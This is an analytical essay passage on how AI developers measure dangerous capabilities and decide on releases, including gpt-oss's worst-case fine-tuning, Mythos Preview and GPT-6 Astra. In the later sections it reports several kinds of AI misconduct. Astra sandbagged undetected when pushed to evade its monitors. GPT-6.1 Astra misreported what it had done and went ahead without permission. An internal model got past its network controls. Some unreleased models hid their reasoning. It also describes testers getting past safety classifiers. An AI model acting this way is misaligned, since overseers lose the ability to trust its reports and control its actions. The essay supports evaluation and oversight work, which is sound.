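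A fourfold interval between comprehensive tests is long compared with how far ahead anyone has forecast abilities that a model still lacks. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues reached that far on only one of four tasks. An ability could therefore appear between two comprehensive tests without much warning, unless the preliminary tests detected it.

In the best clause of this version, Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. A poor test would then lead to stronger precautions instead of permission to go ahead. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out.

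In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was one of the company's thresholds. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

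### Fewer instructions in 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause on fine-tuning for tests and no numerical margin for later improvements. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests, and to publish its findings in Risk Reports every three to six months. A July revision repeats that promise.

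Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that harm is unlikely. For known biological weapons, the argument must cover attacks by individuals and small teams. For AI systems that could automate the research of large expert teams, the attackers it must cover include groups backed by leading states. In both cases the argument must also cover stolen weights.

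This is more flexible, because an argument can include evidence that a checklist would leave out. But an outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic tried hard enough no longer has a written minimum to check against. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, values the new reports for their transparency but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy provides for external reviewers, who should know how tests can mislead, but it requires a full review only for highly capable models whose public reports omit important information.

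One goal in Anthropic's new policy is stricter than anything in the old one. The company wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This is the right comparison for a model with many users, but it applies to the safeguards and doesn't show how capable the model would be without them.

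### OpenAI's "lower bound"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the clearest rule on imitating an attacker. OpenAI tries to measure the full ability that the relevant adversary could extract from the model. It tests with the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. How far it goes also depends on how people will access the model. For example, it would fine-tune the model during testing if it planned to release the weights.

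Because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It says it accounts for this uncertainty and will repeat tests as methods change, but it doesn't say how far below a threshold a score has to be.

| Policy | Required effort | Attacker's resources | Margin for later improvement |
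|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Best known techniques, including fine-tuning and scaffolding | Less than 1% of the model's training cost | Sixfold scaling buffer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strongest settings, hardly any refusals, best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Those of the adversary in the threat model | No number; repeat tests as methods improve |
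| Anthropic, May 2025 | No safety training; at least basic fine-tuning | Those of a realistic attacker | Some headroom, without a number; new full test after fourfold growth or six months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Significant effort" | From individuals to state-backed teams, depending on the threat | No number |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that tests provide a lower bound, but the whole point is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair. Under OpenAI's procedure, a model first takes automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance. If it stays below those scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group may use this lower bound as if it were an upper bound, concluding that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommending no further action.

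OpenAI can reply that its testers imitate the attacker. If they do this well, their best result is a reasonable upper bound on what that attacker could achieve with current methods, as in Redwood Research's argument. That bound doesn't apply to stronger attackers or later methods.

The framework has looser rules for models that OpenAI itself modifies. If a model has been judged below the threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. Most fine-tuning for a product probably adds little dangerous ability, so this avoids a lot of repeated work. But the rule depends on an earlier low result carrying over to the fine-tuned version, which a lower bound cannot guarantee. It is reasonable only if the first tests already included strong fine-tuning or if somebody checks the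 new version for unexpected gains.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to do harm

In August 2025 OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model whose weights it could not recall once released. The model was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, usually called gpt-oss for short. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned a nearly finished version to be as dangerous as they could make it, then used the results in the decision to release the model.

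OpenAI's researchers argued that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor guide to what happens after release, because people regularly publish "uncensored" copies. OpenAI's extra training brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero, and when the tuning was light, scores on general benchmarks stayed intact.

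In the rest of the work, Wallace and colleagues tried to raise gpt-oss's ability in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The adversary could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

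OpenAI calls its threshold for special safeguards High. A model reaches it in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and in hacking by removing bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both areas. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 on the same tests, OpenAI could argue that the fine-tuned model was below High too.

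The comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which OpenAI fine-tuned for harm. To account for the benefit of web browsing, OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that seemed to be based on DeepSeek's model.

### The results in biology

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to answer specialist questions using a web browser. It then gave the model four main tests, most of them harmless in themselves but related to skills needed to make a weapon.

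| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological threats | About 20% | Below o3 | No clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3 | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek |
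| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Drawn from 12 experts with doctorates | Below o3 | Significantly above |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it did better than the human experts. Zero was a true lower bound, but anyone who had relied on it would have missed an expert-level ability hidden mostly by refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

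The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had prepared extra training data for that weakness. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts did not help on the multiple-choice test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it didn't include them.

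These outside results are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which gpt-oss was below o3 on three of four tests. They also leave a fairly thin margin, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. A model that roughly matches o3 is below the High threshold if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, but nobody has shown that it is far below.

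Still, this is much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. It comes from people with more skill and better software than nearly all the novices the biology threshold concerns. But novices could download a version that an expert had fine-tuned and published, so OpenAI was right to imitate such an expert.

### The results in hacking

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held out a harder set from professional contests for the final test. The score on that set rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or did worse.

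OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, where completing an attack took a series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. This suggests that gpt-oss can't automate such an attack, but five networks is a small sample. If they were a random sample of possible targets, zero successes in five would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 45 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

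Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why training helped so little. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no ability hidden by refusals to uncover. Browsing rarely helped, because the fine-tuned model did not try it in 74 percent of cases and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most of the model's failures came from weaknesses in working as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so further practice on security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

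They also tried training on successful solutions from a precursor to o3 and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points. Allowing more attempts would raise scores, but slowly. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set at least once.

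Wallace and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced group could manage 367 attempts when searching public source code for flaws on its own computers, where failures have no consequences. On a live system, that many failures would probably attract attention. The estimate of 367 is also extrapolated and concerns puzzles with a definite answer, so it can't be applied directly to real attacks.

### More money, better data and later methods

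Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base raised its score on a mathematics competition by 62 points, and a similar rise in biology or hacking would have made gpt-oss a very different model. But DeepSeek started from a model that had only been pretrained. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so an outsider likely had less to gain from the same method, and spending more on it would probably add little.

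Better data could improve performance further. OpenAI's collection was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it had many exercises on codes and ciphers but none on real software flaws still unknown to the makers. Government hackers have experience with such flaws. Wallace and colleagues also mention that further pretraining could restore some of the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

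OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in parts of gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. This suggests that restoring the missing data may not improve the model's biology performance much. The comparison is indirect, however, because nobody trained gpt-oss on the missing material. A selection of the most dangerous documents might also matter more than a general increase in biology text.

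The greatest uncertainty is about scaffolding. OpenAI used fairly simple scaffolds that gave the model a browser or a terminal. It acknowledged that other researchers had improved hacking results with scaffolds that track progress and divide the work between several agents. Such scaffolds are meant to help with weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor planning and giving up early. Other models have gained a lot from modest effort of this kind. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, for example, raised an open-weight model's success rate on security exercises by more than 20 percentage points for less than $36. Their exercises were easier than OpenAI's professional set, so gpt-oss might gain less, but a better scaffold could probably add more than the estimated four percentage points.

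OpenAI also cannot know how much later methods will improve gpt-oss. An attacker can train it on the outputs of models that did not exist in August 2025, which may improve it more than the outputs of the precursor to o3 did. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI responds to such changes by monitoring new techniques and testing again. Because gpt-oss is already released, OpenAI could use a worse result only to warn the public and inform its next release.

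The study supports only the narrow conclusion that a skilled group with a few million dollars and the methods of mid-2025 would probably not have raised gpt-oss much above o3 on tests like these. The evidence is stronger for biology than for hacking, because the biology training clearly worked and the model still scored near o3. A failure to improve hacking scores could mean that the model had little untapped ability, or that OpenAI hadn't found the right method.

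### The comparison with other open models

Besides relying on the threshold, OpenAI argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the original gpt-oss did without browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological ability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and they reported that these findings contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI also uses other evidence to decide the overall level of risk, which the paper was not meant to settle.

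OpenAI had made a similar argument when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. This time it had the comparison missing in 2019, because it measured its own model after fine-tuning. It did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them. That error would overstate the added risk from gpt-oss, which is safer than understating it. But scores don't measure how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, and a model that is easier to use could add risk without scoring higher.

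This reasoning creates a larger problem when every developer uses it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points above the best existing one on a test of biological skill. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 does this, but only as long as a fine-tuned model performs near or below a model OpenAI considers safe enough.

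They did not expect that to last. They thought even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need new ways to publish weights safely, such as training that stops others from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and computer attacks.

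## Models withheld or restricted in 2026

OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after its staff fine-tuned a version to do harm and found that it scored close to a model OpenAI considered safe enough. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models whose results were less reassuring. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because its measured hacking ability was already too high, so it hardly mattered how much more ability someone could draw out of the model. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model could hack at a dangerous level, although its tests had not shown this.

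### What Claude Mythos Preview could already do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use in defending that software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction largely to the model's skill at finding security flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The flaws it found included zero-days, which the software's makers didn't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It found these with very little human guidance, and in many cases it also wrote a working exploit.

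Its scores on more standard tests were also high:

- On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, it solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts.
- On CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent on 1,507 tasks with one attempt each, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model.
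- On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote a fully working exploit in about 71 percent of 250 attempts. In earlier work on these flaws, Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts.

The Firefox figure overstates the danger to an ordinary user, because the test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

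The zero-days are the strongest evidence, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. A benchmark score may be too high because the answers were in the model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

All of these results are lower bounds. Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. It ran the standard security tests at the default level of effort with extended reasoning switched off, although the model could use a separate tool to think between steps. Someone who fine-tuned the model on security work or let it reason for longer might have got higher scores. Anthropic didn't need to know how much higher, because the exploits it had already seen justified the decision.

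Anthropic states in a footnote that its written policy did not require it to withhold the model, and under that policy it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It withheld the model based on a judgement about hacking, made outside the policy's formal thresholds. In the same report, Anthropic reasoned differently about automating AI research, where the scores were less clear. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, because the model already did very well on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into a test.

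### The outside tests of Mythos Preview

AISI, the British government's testing body, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had completed all 32.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With three successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. In June, AISI reported that Anthropic's next model had finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview. The apparent improvement since April could be due to chance, a later version of the model, or a larger token budget.

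The exercise is also easier than attacking a well-run company because the simulated networks contain outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody is defending them. The outside testers concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small company networks with weak security, a narrower claim than those in much of the publicity.

They also reported that the model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new flaws in a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The April system card's summary of these tests describes the results as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. But the same passage treats the failure on industrial equipment as a limit on how much the model improved over earlier ones.

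By June, Mythos Preview had completed an industrial exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. This was probably the same exercise it had failed in April, although the April summary doesn't identify that exercise. The April tests used an early version of the model, so different weights may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who had treated the April failure as an upper bound on the model's ability would have been wrong within two months.

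### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, without the safeguards against hacking. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are programs that watch for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two forms explains that when a Fable 5 classifier detects hacking, most interfaces pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

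Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Open-source software: causing a memory-related crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox: writing a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

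ExploitBench breaks the work of exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable achievements. Anthropic also tried a simple kind of elicitation on this test, giving Mythos 5 an automated prompt to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised its average only from 10.44 to 10.75 achievements, so the model had little to gain from persistence alone.

As long as the safeguards work, someone using Fable 5 to hack should get results no better than those in the Opus 4.8 column. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, though only after 27 turns on average. For the public release, the model's ability without safeguards therefore mattered less than how hard it was to get past the classifiers.

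Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of ability. If testers break the safeguards, they prove that somebody can, but if they fail, a better attacker may still succeed. Anthropic's public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two ways to get past the safeguards on particular tasks, but none that worked on most or all tasks. However, the contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself, and participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

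AISI's testers got further in less time. Within a few hours they could make Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a complete one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal method for bypassing them. This plan is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers but would be useless for open weights.

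Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When a model is this close to a threshold, abilities that the tests missed can determine whether the model has crossed it.

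### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Anthropic had faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological weapons and against theft of the weights. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

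Both companies added protection because their evidence was inconclusive. But a developer could honestly say that it "cannot rule out" danger whether the probability is 8 percent or 80 percent. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model that had passed a thorough test still had an 8 percent chance of being dangerous.

The phrase costs little when the response is a filter on a narrow range of biology questions. With GPT-6 Astra, the response was much more expensive. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking. A model is at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

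- it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | Evidence it published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Mentions preliminary tests and expert assessments, without scores | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
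| 18 August | May be Critical | No new results on hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned training run for longer |
| 1 September | Critical | Results on known and unknown flaws | The most advanced hacking features |
| 3 September | Critical | Safety summary and system card | The same features, as the general release began |

The August delays had more than one cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's early results as reasons for slowing down. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the Astra results alone would have delayed the work.

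### What changed between 7 August and 1 September

By September, OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the phrase "cannot rule out". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same software that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

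For the third result, experts had Astra work on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. As with Mythos Preview, contamination can't explain this result. It is also much closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score, because the model did what the threshold describes.

OpenAI did not publish the preliminary scores from early August, so readers cannot tell how much they differed from the later ones. It says only that it gathered more evidence and ran further tests. The model may not have improved at all in those weeks. More likely, the company tested more closely for an ability it had already partly seen, and its reason for restricting Astra changed from not knowing the limit of the model's abilities to having measured this one.

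Even so, the classification involved some judgement. The threshold requires success against "many" protected systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, found that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for Astra. On a harder test that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra found several zero-days, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category. These failures suggest that Astra was nearer the bottom of the Critical level than the top. They don't show that OpenAI was wrong, because these results are also lower bounds on what Astra can do.

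OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests in a set of prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version would help with defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced features first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to trusted defenders.

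OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this of its own accord, but the finding will make low scores harder to trust. Redwood Research's argument that a good test team can set an upper bound on what a model can do assumed that models could not yet underperform on selected tasks, and that assumption no longer looks safe for Astra. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't fake the discovery of a real flaw.

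### Models held back for their behaviour

OpenAI soon abandoned another release for a reason unrelated to a capability threshold. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported that after internal tests the company had dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

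Measuring GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities more accurately would not have changed this decision. A model that does things nobody asked for can be unfit for release even if it is no more capable than one already on sale. Fine-tuning might reduce the problem, which is presumably why OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead.

The companies also became more worried about models they had not released to anyone. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the controls on its network access, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

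Six days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen people thought the gap between what the models could do and what people could control was growing. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some unreleased models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The sources are mostly anonymous and the companies published no test results with the story, so the story is better evidence of how worried the staff were than of what the models could do.

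On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, and that chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay a precaution and not a response to a particular risk. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had already postponed launches because the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse.

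Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. The company told Axios that keeping a model inside the laboratory doesn't make it safe, and the wait addresses a danger from internal use that withholding the model from the public can't reduce.

### The sceptics' case

Many people doubted that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as the decision to withhold it implied. One objection is that it was close to the existing trend, and Anthropic's own analysis gives this some support. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into an index, adapted from Epoch AI's, and compared the latest rate of improvement in its own models with the earlier rate. The latest rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on where Anthropic divided the series. That puts Mythos Preview above the trend, but the estimate was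 very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and it also depended on which benchmarks Anthropic included.

The objection matters less for the release decision than it seems. A steady trend will eventually cross any fixed threshold, and the model that crosses it may improve on its predecessor by no more than usual. An overall index can also hide sudden changes in particular skills, like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic. For example, Opus 4.6 wrote two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote about 177 in 250.

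Another complaint is that cheaper models can find similar flaws, which is at least partly right. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had put on general sale, was less than six points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Anthropic also suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had picked out the same two promising Firefox flaws as Mythos Preview. But Sonnet couldn't turn them into exploits, and it did better when Anthropic removed them from the test and it had to look elsewhere. Opus 4.8 was also almost 80 points behind Mythos 5 at writing full Firefox exploits.

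The difference matters because an attacker needs a working exploit. But it doesn't settle what a skilled person could do with a cheaper model. If the model finds the flaw, a human expert might be able to supply the step it can't manage. A fair comparison would require giving the cheaper model good scaffolding and a comparable budget, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

Sceptics also point to commercial motives, arguing that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company's next product. People said the same about GPT-2. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares jumped when it paused its releases eleven days later, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

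A company can profit from caution and still have good reasons for it, and one rise in a share price is weak evidence of motive. Amodei called the delays costly, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Employees who spoke to Axios had the opposite worry, that executives would put commercial interests before safety. Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's motives is a better answer to the sceptics. Examples are AISI's and Irregular's tests, or a flaw that the software's makers can confirm. Most of the evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that Anthropic held back in November is not of this kind.

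### Compared with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Weak scores on most practical tasks; fluent samples of text | Working exploits for unknown flaws; very high security scores | Strong preliminary security results, which OpenAI did not publish |
| Inferred | Fine-tuning and larger models would add much more | Wide access would help attackers as well as defenders | The model might be at the Critical level |
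| Held back | The three larger sets of weights | Access for everyone except selected partners | Some training and internal use; later, advanced hacking features |
| For how long | Up to nine months | Nine weeks, until the public got a similar model with safeguards | 27 days, and longer for the advanced features |

In 2019 OpenAI had to base its argument on what GPT-2 might become, because the model's scores showed nothing harmful. Anthropic had to infer almost nothing about Mythos Preview's ability, though it still had to guess how attackers would use the model and how quickly defenders could fix the flaws. OpenAI's position on Astra in early August was closer to its position in 2019, except that it had tested the dangerous skill directly and within four weeks had replaced the inference with a measurement. The evidence on misuse of GPT-2, such as the Cornell survey of its news stories and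 the Middlebury fine-tuning study, came out over the nine months after the announcement.

The delays in 2026 were shorter but had a clearer purpose. Jeremy Howard had compared withholding GPT-2 to warning software makers about a flaw before publishing it. The comparison applied literally to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before a similar model reached the public.

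OpenAI ended its staged release in 2019 by publishing all of GPT-2's weights. Fable 5 and Astra were released to the public only as restricted services, and their weights stayed on the companies' servers. Users of Fable 5 used the same weights as Anthropic's trusted partners, but with a set of classifiers in place, which AISI's testers had begun to get past before the model was released.
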